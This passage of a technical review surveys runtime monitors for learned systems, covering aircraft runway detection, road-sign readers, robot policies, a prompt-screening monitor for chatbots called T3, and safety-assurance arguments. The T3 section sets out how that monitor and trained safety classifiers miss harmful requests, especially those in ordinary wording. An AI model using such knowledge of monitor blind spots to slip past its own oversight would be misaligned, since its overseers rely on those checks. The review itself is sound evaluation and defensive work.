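| ODD and input | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% |
| ODD and box | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| Input and box | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% |
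| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the three monitors cut the residual hazard from 20.2% to 10.5%. They also rejected many images that the network had handled correctly, amounting to 31.1% of all images and 39% of the network's correct answers. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another but leave too little availability for a safety-critical system.

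The monitors look less effective in the last column. If a monitor rejected images at random, the network would be wrong on about 20% of the rejected images, because that is its overall error rate. The figures for the ODD and input monitors are barely higher. Together, the three monitors reject 41% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have lowered the residual hazard to about 12%. The network was still wrong on 18% of the images that all three monitors accepted. Only the box monitor, which uses the network's own activations, was clearly better than chance at picking out errors.

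The network was right on 80% of the images inside the landing cone and 78% of those outside it, so being within the ODD made little difference here to whether an image was within the model scope.

### Corrupted runway images

The researchers then altered the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. The ODD monitor could not detect these changes, because the aircraft's recorded position and attitude stayed the same. The table shows some results for the other two monitors, again as shares of all images.

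| Images | Network wrong | Input monitor: errors caught | Input monitor: correct answers rejected | Box monitor: errors caught | Box monitor: correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.2% | 4.1% | 15.0% | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| Noise, mild | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| Noise, medium | 60.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 3.7% | 14.6% |
| Fog, severe | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
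| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Brightness, severe | 60.5% | 60.5% | 39.5% | 20.4% | 9.8% |

With mild noise, the input monitor rejected 99.8% of the images, although the network was right on 68.1% of them. Dario and colleagues consider such high rejection rates acceptable because these corruptions are rare. Their reasoning holds if each occurrence is brief, but a slightly noisy camera could make the system unavailable for a whole approach.

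Frosted blur had the opposite effect. At medium severity, the network's error rate nearly doubled, but the input monitor rejected 19.4% of the images, almost the same share as without corruption. The blur evidently left the four image properties within their usual ranges. Cima and colleagues recommend similar measures, including brightness, contrast and entropy. They note that if these values have the wrong distribution, so do the images, but that normal values do not establish that the images are familiar.

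The box monitor missed most errors on noisy images. With medium noise, the network was wrong on only about 20% of the images the monitor rejected, compared with 60% of all images, so the monitor did worse than rejecting images at random. One likely reason is that it checks only the runways the network detects, and there may be no detection to check when noise hides the runway completely. Dario and colleagues recommend running the input monitor first and using the box monitor for finer decisions about the images that pass.

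### Monitors trained on degraded images

If a designer knows that fog or blur will occur, they can measure the network's accuracy under those conditions in advance. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) uses such measurements to train a monitor. Its example is a network that reads speed-limit signs with 98% accuracy on clean images.

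They first chose two effects of bad weather, haze and blur. Haze of strength ε mixes each pixel x with a haze colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

With five levels of haze and five of blur, including none, there are 25 combinations. The researchers applied each combination to 4,110 images of signs, which gave 102,750 images in 25 sets, and measured the network's accuracy on each set. They then labelled every image in a set according to that accuracy:

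| Network's accuracy on the set | Number of sets | Response by the car |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 15 | drive normally |
| 40% to 70% | 7 | limit the top speed |
| below 40% | 3 | stop or hand over to a person |

Finally, they trained a second network to predict the label from an image alone. It was right on 92% of the test images, compared with 60% for a monitor that always output "drive normally".

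This monitor responds to how much a condition harms the network's performance, not to how unusual the condition looks, so it can let the car continue in thin haze that an envelope would reject. With the same thresholds, the runway network's 68% accuracy under mild noise would lead to restricted operation, whereas the input monitor rejected almost every image.

The 92% figure is probably too high. Vardal and colleagues shuffled the images before splitting them, so different versions of the same photograph almost certainly appeared in both the training and test data. Also, each label applies to a whole set of images. In a set where the network is 75% accurate, the monitor learns to output "drive normally" for every image, including the quarter that the network gets wrong.

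Like any classifier trained on known bad examples, this monitor may mislabel images from conditions the designer did not include, such as snow on the sign. An envelope fitted to all 25 sets could run alongside it and flag images unlike any in those sets, while the trained monitor handles the conditions the designer has tested.

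## Language models and other systems trained on very broad data

The methods described so far need training data that the designer can inspect. A company that builds a homework assistant on another firm's language model rarely has such data. The model's developer trained it on much of the public web, and the company can't search or sample that text. Even a full copy would be of limited use, because a region around that much text would accept almost any readable request, including ones that a homework assistant should refuse.

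The company can often find out when the training data end. *LUNA* (2023), which presents a framework for analysing language models, notes that developers typically disclose this date. Questions about later events can then be classed as unfamiliar. But the date doesn't help identify older subjects that the web covers thinly. Each new model also has a later cutoff, so test questions chosen as unfamiliar soon need replacing.

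### A reference set in place of the training data

Designers usually fit the region to a reference set instead, a smaller collection of inputs that they consider acceptable or expect in use. The fitting methods stay the same, but "inside" now means that an input resembles the intended use, regardless of what the model learned. If the homework assistant's reference set contains only mathematics problems, a request for a recipe falls outside, although the model's training data probably included many recipes. A problem from an obscure branch of mathematics may fall inside, even if the training data contained almost nothing on it and the model gets it wrong. Such a region is closer to a learned ODD than to an envelope around the training data.

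Unfamiliar inputs are easier to flag when a model is meant to handle only one subject. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) report that nearly all methods can separate mathematics problems from texts about philosophy, literature or cooking, often almost perfectly. With their own method, T3, they attempt the much harder task of describing the acceptable requests to a general-purpose chatbot.

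### How T3 scores a prompt

A safety classifier learns from labelled examples of harmful prompts, so a new kind of harmful prompt may resemble none of them. T3 instead models only acceptable prompts. Ganguly and colleagues argue that these form a typical set, a fairly compact region of the feature space, and that prompts designed to exploit a model must depart from ordinary language. The second claim is weaker, because a person can ask for something harmful in ordinary language.

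The reference set contains about 40,000 prompts from public collections, including Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. The paper's main text describes the set as free of harmful examples, but the appendix lists a fourth source, Anthropic's hh-rlhf. The researchers observe that even the approved responses in that collection contain a lot of toxic language.

Three pretrained text encoders each turn a prompt into a list of numbers. For each encoder, T3 then calculates four quantities from nearest neighbours:

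- Precision is 1 if the prompt is closer to some reference prompt than that reference prompt's own k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set, and 0 otherwise.
- Density grows with the number of reference prompts for which this is true.
- Recall is the share of reference prompts that are closer to the new prompt than its k-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts under test.
- Coverage is 1 if there is at least one such reference prompt, and 0 otherwise.

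A Gaussian mixture or a one-class SVM, fitted to these twelve numbers for acceptable prompts, gives the final score.

### T3 beside trained safety classifiers

Ganguly and colleagues report FPR95 and define it as a false-alarm rate, but the printed figures don't fit that definition. In a test with 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, the figure is 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 harmful prompts but no whole number of the 250 safe ones. Results on other small collections follow the same pattern. So the figures are probably miss rates at a 5% false-alarm rate, and the table treats them that way. If so, the abstract's "false positive" reductions of up to 40 times are reductions in misses.

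DuoGuard, PolyGuard and Llama Guard 3 are trained safety classifiers, and Perspective is an online service that rates the toxicity of comments. The T3 column shows the version that uses a one-class SVM.

| Harmful texts | T3 | DuoGuard | PolyGuard | Llama Guard 3 | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (tweets) | 2% | 75% | 53% | 70% | 52% |
| Davidson (tweets) | 4% | 62% | 22% | 66% | 11% |
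| Civil Comments (news comments) | 17% | 67% | 54% | 82% | 14% |
| AdvBench (requests) | 17% | 93% | 67% | 75% | 96% |
| HarmBench (requests) | 59% | 96% | 65% | 36% | 95% |
| MaliciousInstruct (requests) | 68% | 100% | 78% | 93% | 100% |
| BeaverTails (requests) | 88% | 81% | 73% | 94% | 84% |

T3's best results come from the tweets, where it had an advantage over classifiers trained to recognise harm. The safe prompts in these tests came from the same collections as the reference set, so T3 could flag a tweet simply because it doesn't read like a request to a chatbot. When the harmful texts were also requests, T3 still did far better on AdvBench, but Llama Guard 3 beat it on HarmBench, and three of the four alternatives beat it on BeaverTails.

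Recall and coverage gave T3 another advantage, because they depend on the other prompts under test. Suppose k is 5 and there are 1,000 prompts under test, all from the same source as the reference set. For a given test prompt, a reference prompt is as likely as any of the other 999 test prompts to be among the nearest five, so the average recall is 0.5%. If the test prompts are all insulting tweets, they lie close together, hardly any reference prompt is nearer than the fifth neighbour, and recall drops towards zero.

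One harmful prompt among 999 acceptable ones also has an average recall of 0.5%, because the reference prompts and the acceptable test prompts are still equally likely to be nearest to it. Coverage is no more informative, so in ordinary traffic, where harmful prompts are rare, T3 has to rely on precision and density. A version with only those two missed 21% to 35% of harmful texts on four collections, while the full score missed 0.1% to 1.6%.

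Barkley and colleagues found that larger image encoders made near inputs easier to detect, but T3 performed worse with larger text encoders. Its one-class SVM version missed 16% to 41% of harmful texts on six toxicity collections with encoders of 4 and 8 billion parameters, compared with 2% to 19% with the original three encoders.

### Unusual requests, ordinary wording and new languages

A farmer's question about storing pesticides may be harmless but unlike anything in a general reference set. As with the tunnel frames, an average false-alarm budget doesn't protect a small group. If farmers send 1% of all prompts, a monitor with a 5% budget could reject all of theirs and still be within budget.

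Ganguly and colleagues used the OR-Bench collection to test T3 on harmless prompts that chatbots tend to refuse. They refitted T3 to 3,500 of these prompts, then tested it on 1,500 others and 600 toxic ones. The better version of T3 missed 22% of the toxic prompts, compared with 15% for Llama Guard 3, 44% for DuoGuard and 53% for PolyGuard. T3 can evidently learn to accept harmless prompts like these from thousands of similar examples, but the test doesn't show how it treats them when the reference set has none.

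Harmful requests in ordinary wording are the hardest for T3. Besides the misses on MaliciousInstruct and BeaverTails, its two versions missed 81% and 88% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, which pairs harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording. However, T3 missed only two of the 46 harmful prompts mentioned above, which other researchers had written to look innocent. Those prompts are few and come from a single source, so T3 may have flagged them for how they were written rather than for their intent.

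In another test, the researchers used the approved responses in hh-rlhf as the reference set and treated the rejected ones as harmful. No method did much better than guessing. The researchers attribute this to toxic language among the approved responses, but the two groups were also nearly identical in the encoder's features.

On harmful prompts in 14 languages, T3's AUROC stayed between 0.977 and 0.982, while DuoGuard's ranged from 0.83 in Russian to 0.99 in French. DuoGuard scored higher in five languages, including English. T3's reference set for this test was 30,000 prompts from OpenAssistant, a multilingual collection, and the paper mentions no language filter. The set may therefore have included other languages, although the abstract presents T3 as trained only on English.

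The test also paired harmful prompts in each language with safe prompts from the general set. A monitor that rejected everything in Japanese could score very well on the Japanese part, so the results don't establish that T3 accepts harmless Japanese requests. The tests on specialist subjects have the same problem. T3 missed under 1% of policy violations about computer code and human resources, but a programmer would also need to know how many ordinary coding questions it rejects.

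### Robot policies learned from demonstrations

A robot policy turns camera images and joint positions into movements. In imitation learning, the policy learns from recordings of a person operating the robot. Here the designer does have the training data but still has to choose a reference set, which is usually successful runs only, because failures are too varied to list. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), one policy tried to put a square nut on a peg and failed differently across runs: it dropped the nut early, dropped it late, left it tilted or never picked it up.

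Their system, FAIL-Detect, computes a score from the robot's latest observations. They compared several scores, and the most reliable uses a network f that learns, from successful demonstrations, to connect each observation O with random noise. At runtime, the monitor calculates

Z = O + f(O) and score = ‖Z‖²

The noise has a mean of zero, so training pushes f(O) towards −O for familiar observations, which keeps their scores low. Training doesn't do this for unfamiliar observations, and their scores tend to be higher.

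Scores also rise and fall during a normal run, so the threshold changes with time:

ηₜ = μₜ + h × sₜ

Here μₜ is the average score at time t over one group of successful runs, and sₜ accounts for how much scores vary at that time. The designer uses a second group of successful runs to set h, applying a conformal threshold to each run's largest deviation from μₜ in units of sₜ, as with a car's whole journeys. With a false-alarm budget of 5%, at most one successful run in twenty should raise an alarm at any point.

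Xu and colleagues calibrated the system on 747 to 989 successful runs for each of four simulated tasks, with one type of policy, and on 17 to 30 successful runs for tasks with real robots, such as folding a towel. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 50%. With the best score for each task, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. A designer would have to pick one score in advance and could expect somewhat lower accuracy.

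A policy can succeed in an unfamiliar scene, which is part of the difficulty and is Guérin and colleagues' objection in another setting. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore raise an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions are uncertain. They sample many possible action sequences and estimate their entropy, which is high when the samples form no clear groups and low when they fall into a few, even if those groups are far apart, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. Over five tasks, the combination averaged 78% balanced accuracy, compared with 69% for FAIL-Detect's score. It caught 91% of failures but raised false alarms on 35% of successful runs. When either signal alone could trigger an alarm, the monitor caught every failure but raised false alarms on 95%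 of successful runs.

Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, use a vision-language model to filter out harmless changes. When their monitor flags a frame, the model compares it with a frame from a demonstration and judges whether the difference threatens the task. For example, the robot should stop for a spilled cup but not for a person walking past in the background. The filter reduces false alarms but also discards a few real failures, and it makes the monitor depend on another broadly trained model.

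None of these systems can guarantee that it will catch a given share of failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that such a guarantee would require calibration on both successful and unsuccessful runs.

### Long inputs, changing use and refitting

An image classifier handles one picture at a time, but a conversation or a robot's task takes many steps, and each step can look normal even when the sequence is wrong. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a task that requires pressing buttons in a particular order. Their monitor cannot check that order.

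In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) score short sequences instead. Their model learns what the camera should show after the robot's next four commands, given four past frames, and the monitor measures how badly the actual frame fits. They set each task's threshold from the highest scores in a small set of successful runs. With the robot's wrist camera, the monitor caught 95.6% of 320 failed runs, with an average delay of about a second, and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. When they retrained with different random seeds, detection averaged 93.4% and false alarms 4.7%. The researchers deliberately caused 230 of the failures, for instance by opening the gripper or freezing the camera, and failures that develop gradually may be harder to catch.

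A chatbot's text keeps growing while the monitor runs. Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into software that serves language models and checked the output about every 20 tokens, which slowed generation by 1.5% to 6%. Repeated checks also cause more false alarms. A designer can limit these by calibrating on the highest score in each conversation, as the robot monitors do for each run. A monitor that checks only the complete text may miss an unusual paragraph in a long document if that paragraph barely changes the encoder's summary of the document.

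The way a system is used can also change after deployment. Xu and colleagues tested their robots on a crumpled towel with a spatula beside it, and on a green towel when the demonstrations had shown only white and grey ones. The policies still succeeded in 52% to 76% of these runs, but with the original thresholds most scores flagged most runs, in some cases including nearly all the successful ones. The researchers suggest that slow, jerky successes should perhaps count as failures. They also recalibrated on 17 to 20 successful runs from each new setting. Only 13 or 14 of those runs were available to set h, so the lowest false-alarm rate they could guarantee was about 7%, above the intended 5%.

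How often a designer has to refit the region depends partly on where the features come from. T3's encoders are separate from the chatbot, so updating the chatbot doesn't change the scores of incoming prompts. FAIL-Detect takes its image features from an encoder trained together with the policy, so retraining the policy means refitting the monitor too.

New examples are much easier to get for text than for robots. T3's performance levelled off after about 500 to 1,000 acceptable prompts, which a person could review in a few days. For a robot, someone has to run the policy in the new setting, ignore the alarms and record which runs succeed.

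## From a familiar input to a safety argument

Testing alone cannot show that a passenger aircraft is safe enough. Rushby cites US guidance under which no catastrophic failure should occur in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. That is about a billion flight hours, while tests can cover perhaps 100,000. Suppose that every failure probability per hour is equally plausible before testing. After n hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another m hours without one is

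(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

With 100,000 hours of testing, this is 50% for the next 100,000 hours and 0.01% for the next billion.

The remaining confidence must come from examining how engineers designed and built the system. With conventional software, they can check the code against written requirements. A trained network has only its training data, so Rushby considered whether a safety argument could rely on the data instead.

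### Rushby's argument

The argument, from the 2018 talk, has four premises:

- The model generalises correctly from its training data.
- The training data leave out no important scenario.
- The current input is close to the training data.
- Nobody has altered the input to mislead the model.

If all four hold, the system can rely on the model's output for this input. An envelope checks closeness at runtime, but engineers have to establish generalisation and coverage beforehand. Rushby called correct generalisation "arguable", admitted he did not really know how to measure coverage, and assumed both in order to continue. He proposed using a second, trustworthy learned system to check for closeness and for altered inputs. He had "no evidence that it works" but planned to try it.

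### Errors close to the training data

As the runway test showed, a model can be wrong even on inputs that every monitor accepts. Let π be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, M the monitor's miss rate, and e_in and e_out the model's error rates on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to the model's errors and false alarms are rare enough to ignore, the share of inputs with an uncaught error is

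(1 − π) × e_in + π × M × e_out

Suppose 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and the model is wrong on 0.1% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones. A monitor that misses 10% of unfamiliar inputs reduces uncaught errors from 0.60% of inputs to 0.15%. A monitor with no misses would still leave 0.10%, all on familiar inputs.

One reply is to prove that the model's answer cannot change between a training input and a new one nearby. Suppose no class score changes by more than L per unit of distance, and the correct class leads every other by at least m at the training input. At distance d, the leading score has fallen by at most Ld and any other has risen by at most Ld. The answer therefore stays the same if

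d < m/(2L)

With a lead of 4 and L = 10, the model gives the same answer everywhere within 0.2 of the training input. If the envelope accepted only inputs within such a distance of a training input, every accepted input, even a deliberately altered one, would be guaranteed to get the same answer as the training input near it.

The *correct* answer would also have to stay the same, but a distant pedestrian may occupy only a few pixels, so a small change to the image could change the correct answer. Such guarantees are also hard to obtain for large networks. According to the National Academies, researchers benchmark the leading verification methods on small-image datasets such as CIFAR-10, and these methods are orders of magnitude behind the networks used for perception.

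### Scenarios missing from the data

A scenario missing from the training data does not necessarily make the system unsafe. If the car's training footage contains no overturned trailers, a frame showing one should fall outside the envelope, and the car can respond cautiously. But feature collapse can keep the frame inside the envelope, and the National Academies warn that even very diverse training data cannot guarantee that every new kind of object gets distinct features.

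A scenario can also be present in the data but poorly learned, because training tends to fit common cases better than rare ones. Ten frames of overturned trailers might be enough to bring similar frames inside the envelope, but too few to teach the model to recognise them. Adding those frames could then make the system less safe, because similar frames would no longer be flagged even though the model still gets them wrong.

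The National Academies suggest starting with a catalogue of scenarios and specifying how much data each one needs. Several teams can draw up these requirements independently. Good agreement between their versions is a sign that the requirements are valid, though all the teams could still overlook the same scenario.

### Altered inputs and abrupt changes

An attacker can change a model's answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) mentions stickers that make a classifier misread real traffic signs, and a study that easily bypassed ten methods for detecting altered images. Jha, Rushby and Shankar think the problem extends beyond deliberate attacks. For every correctly classified image, there may be several incorrectly classified ones only a few pixel changes away. An envelope loose enough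 to accept new familiar images will probably accept many of these misclassified images too.

Rushby adds a check that the model's interpretation changes smoothly over time. If the model labels successive frames "stop sign, stop sign, stop sign, birdcage, stop sign", the "birdcage" label is probably a mistake.

This check could have helped in Arizona in 2018, when an Uber self-driving car hit and killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road with a bicycle. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle, other or unknown. Each time, it did not use her earlier positions to predict her path, so it never established where she was going. A smoothness check could have flagged the changing labels, although the car would also have needed a suitable response, such as slowing down.

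The check cannot catch an error that persists. If a sticker makes the model misread a sign the same way in every frame, the answers stay consistent and the check passes them. A strict check would also sometimes reject a correct answer just when the car needs it, because real scenes can change abruptly, for example when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van.

### What the group tried next

By 2020, Jha and colleagues considered it prudent to check whether inputs resemble the training data, but wrote that such methods "do not contribute greatly to assurance". Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2022) concluded in a later talk that detecting inputs far from the training data brings some improvement, but not to the required level, which they put beyond 10⁻⁹.

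They proposed *predictive processing* instead. The system maintains a model of its surroundings, such as a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. It uses this model to predict what each sensor will detect next, then measures the prediction error. It makes a small correction if the error is small and runs further checks if the error is large. For example, if an overturned lorry hides the cars beyond it, those cars disappear from the camera's list of objects. This contradicts the prediction even if the camera's network does not recognise the lorry.

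Predictive processing can have blind spots too. If the network cannot detect red cars, the system predicts no red cars and detects none, so no prediction error occurs before a collision. Jha and colleagues suggest using a few million miles of simulated driving to look for such faults during development.

In *Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models*, Roy, Cobb and colleagues present a monitor with two layers. One layer estimates the joint density of the network's inputs, outputs and explanations for its decisions, so it works much like an envelope. The other learns how objects in a scene usually relate to each other, which lets it flag a familiar object in an unlikely place. They report that the monitor can recognise both unfamiliar inputs and objects that are out of context.

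Jha (2025) describes further scores that compare a network's results before and after a transformation whose effect is known, such as dropping or reordering video frames. These scores test detection but do not establish the very low failure rates that Rushby's argument requires. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby describe predictive processing only as a possible way to build assured models.

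### Independent failures

The earlier formula for uncaught errors assumed that the monitor's misses were unrelated to the model's errors. Suppose the model and the monitor each fail on 10% of unfamiliar inputs. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1%. If they fail on exactly the same inputs, both fail on 10% and the monitor prevents no errors. In the best case, they never fail on the same input, and the monitor catches every error the model makes on these inputs.

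Some inputs are hard for both. Let a(x) be the chance that the model fails on input x, and b(x) the chance that the monitor does. Even if chance decides the two outcomes separately for each input, the average rate of joint failure is

mean of a(x) × mean of b(x) + covariance of a(x) and b(x)

For example, suppose a fifth of unfamiliar inputs are hard, and the model and the monitor each fail independently on half of those and on none of the others. Each fails on 10% of unfamiliar inputs overall, but they fail together on 5%, rather than the 1% expected if their failures were independent across all unfamiliar inputs.

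Shared features make the model and the envelope more likely to fail together. In the cow-on-the-road example, feature collapse leads the model to give a wrong answer and an envelope in the same features to accept the frame. A separate encoder may avoid this, but a dirty lens would still affect both networks. If the model and the monitor learn from the same data, a gap or systematic error in those data can also affect both. Jha and colleagues consider independent failures more plausible for different kinds of sensor, such as a camera and a radar.

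In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby warn against just multiplying failure rates. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 uses would fail together once in 100 million uses if their failures were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to confirm independence, although modest confidence in it is achievable. Confirming the combined rate with 95% confidence by direct testing would take about 300 million uses without a failure. They add that some situations are hard for any system to interpret, and they doubt that any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under a car's wheels, as happened in an accident involving a Cruise robotaxi.

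### Guards with and without machine learning

A very simple monitor offers a way around the problem of independence, because it may have no faults at all. Rushby describes a theory, developed with Littlewood and others, that uses this possibility. If the main system fails with probability q on each use and the monitor is fault-free with probability p, the chance of an uncaught failure is at most

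q × (1 − p)

even if a faulty monitor would catch nothing. With q = 0.001 and p = 0.99, the limit is 1 in 100,000. An envelope cannot normally use this result, because it may miss unfamiliar inputs even if its code has no faults.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide systems into two groups according to their guards, the components that check behaviour at runtime and intervene:

- **Assuredly guarded systems** have guards that engineers can verify by conventional means. For example, an ordinary navigation system can check that a drone stays within its permitted airspace, and an ordinary guidance system can steer it back.
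- **Unassuredly guarded systems** have guards that themselves depend on machine learning. A self-driving car's guard might use simple, verified rules to check each planned movement, but take the positions of other road users from a neural network. If the network misses a pedestrian, the guard checks the plan against a scene without one.

An envelope in a network's image features belongs to the second group. A region in directly measured variables, like the one Christensen and colleagues fitted to flight records, needs no neural network at runtime, and engineers can verify the code that checks whether an input falls inside it. This verification shows that the monitor checks the region correctly, but not that the region is safe.

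Conventional guards are often crude. An automatic emergency brake may stop the car abruptly, and tests by the American Automobile Association found current ones ineffective against side collisions at junctions. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend several layers, as in nuclear power stations. There, a control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within safe limits, and a highly assured shutdown system acts as the last resort.

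In their example for cars, the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A conventional backup would brake hard at the last moment. A separate learned safety system, which treats the object as an unknown obstruction, can change lanes earlier. An envelope could serve in this middle layer, where modest evidence could be enough because the envelope has to reduce the number of emergency interventions but does not have to guarantee safety.

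Backup guards can also be specialised for narrow sets of conditions, which Bloomfield and Rushby call micro-ODDs. They suggest radar with emergency braking for dense traffic, and longer-range cameras with speed control for motorways. The car would need an assured detector to recognise which micro-ODD it is in, but they expect this to be fairly simple.

### A formally verified stall detector

Cruz-Camacho, Amer and colleagues mathematically prove some properties of a fitted region in *Formal Safety Envelopes for Provably Accurate State Classification by Data-Driven Flight Models*. Their detector identifies an aerodynamic stall from vibrations in a wing. They call the region a "safety envelope", but it is a data envelope combined with a check on the classifier's confidence.

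The data came from a prototype wing tested in a wind tunnel at 266 combinations of airspeed and angle to the airflow, called flight states. For each flight state θ, the researchers fitted a bell curve with average μ_θ and standard deviation σ_θ to the energy of a sensor's vibration signal. They used simulations to determine which states were stalls.

A new measurement x must pass two tests. It must be close to at least one known state:

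|x − μ_θ| < zσ_θ for some θ

and the probability of either "stall" or "no stall", given x, must be at least τ. The designer chooses z and τ. If x fails either test, it is outside the envelope and the detector does not classify it.

The table shows an example with invented numbers. The state without a stall has an average of 1 and the state with a stall has an average of 2, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. The settings are z = 3 and τ = 0.9.

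| Measurement | Distance to the nearer average | Probability of stall | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 standard deviation | 0.06% | no stall |
| 1.5 | 2.5 standard deviations | 50% | not in the envelope |
| 1.8 | 1 standard deviation | 99.94% | stall |
| 5.0 | 15 standard deviations | almost 100% | not in the envelope |

The measurement of 1.5 is familiar but ambiguous. The measurement of 5.0 resembles neither state, perhaps because the sensor has failed, but the classifier classifies it with extremely high confidence.

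The next table gives the paper's results for one sensor, with settings chosen to balance correct answers against errors.

| Airspeed | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Not in the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 metres per second | 99.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 20 metres per second | 92.9% | 0.9% | 6.2% |
| Unknown | 70.2% | 3.3% | 26.4% |

Knowing the airspeed helps because a signal energy of 1 suggests a stall at 6 metres per second but no stall at 20. A second sensor also helps. With different settings, two sensors gave 79.0% correct and 1.0% wrong answers at unknown airspeed. All these percentages come from the fitted bell curves, not from new flights.

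Cruz-Camacho and colleagues used Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that a measurement is in the envelope exactly when it passes both tests. They also generated a working monitor for the closeness test from the verified definitions. The proofs assume that the measurements follow bell curves and that every flight state is equally likely. The proofs cannot establish that the wind-tunnel states cover the states a wing will encounter in flight. They also use exact real numbers, while the monitor uses rounded ones, and the researchers leave the effects of rounding to future work.

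### Responding to an alarm

Jha and colleagues describe three ways a system can respond to a large prediction error. It can adjust its sensing, its model of the surroundings, or its situation. The same responses could follow an envelope alarm. If fog hides the lane markings, a car could use radar to track neighbouring cars and infer the lanes from their movements. It could also treat the positions of other road users as less certain and leave more room. If the sun dazzles its cameras, it could move into the shade of a lorry.

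The National Academies recommend cautious actions that also gather information. If the car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down and move closer, which may let it recognise the object. At night, it could turn up its headlights. If the object is new and seems able to move, the car should leave a very large safety margin. An envelope alarm may not show which response is right, because the score alone does not distinguish fog from a strange object.

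Handing over to a person is another option, but Rushby criticises how aircraft automation does this. When conditions become difficult, current systems disengage without warning and leave the problem to the pilot. Human pilots hand over explicitly, with phrases such as "your airplane". If the automation acts as a copilot, it may have nobody to hand over to, so it needs its own fallback. Rushby's example is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its airspeed sensors failed. The standard advice to pilots in that situation is to maintain pitch and thrust, and Rushby argues that automation could do this too.

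A fallback can introduce new dangers. Suppose the main system moves towards the edge of the lane to give a cyclist plenty of room. Jha and colleagues point out that a simple lane-keeping function could override that move and steer the car back towards the cyclist. Rushby likewise calls false alarms a danger as well as a nuisance.

Alarms are also useful after the event. The National Academies want developers to collect data on each new kind of object, retrain the model and adjust the system's behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend *safety performance indicators*, which measure whether the supporting claims in a safety argument, such as a claim that a car stays at least a metre from pedestrians, hold in practice. The rate of envelope alarms could serve as an indicator for the claim that the training data cover the operating conditions. A persistent rise would be a reason to doubt that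 claim, even without any accidents.

### Regulatory and design guidance

European aviation rules for AI are still in development. EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements as independent of any particular technology. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific domains.

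EASA's earlier Concept Paper deals with monitoring more directly, and EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* includes out-of-distribution detection in the safety assessment of a neural network. For unmanned aircraft, the industry standard F3269-17 endorses using conventional software to monitor more complex functions.

The National Academies' advisory report recommends a separate novelty detector for each learned component, plus a detector that recognises when the system leaves its operational domain. To build the domain detector, developers should collect examples on all sides of the domain and train a classifier to recognise the boundary. A separate team should collect the data for verification.

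To test a novelty detector, developers should list the ways inputs might vary, such as the size, colour and speed of other vehicles, and keep some new kinds of input out of training. They can then measure how detection of these held-out kinds improves as they train on more of the other new kinds, and extrapolate the trend to estimate the remaining error rate. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, also call for methods that handle novel situations throughout a system's life cycle.

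The extrapolation is valid only if the new inputs developers already know about are representative of those the system will encounter. The National Academies acknowledge that nobody can check this before deployment.
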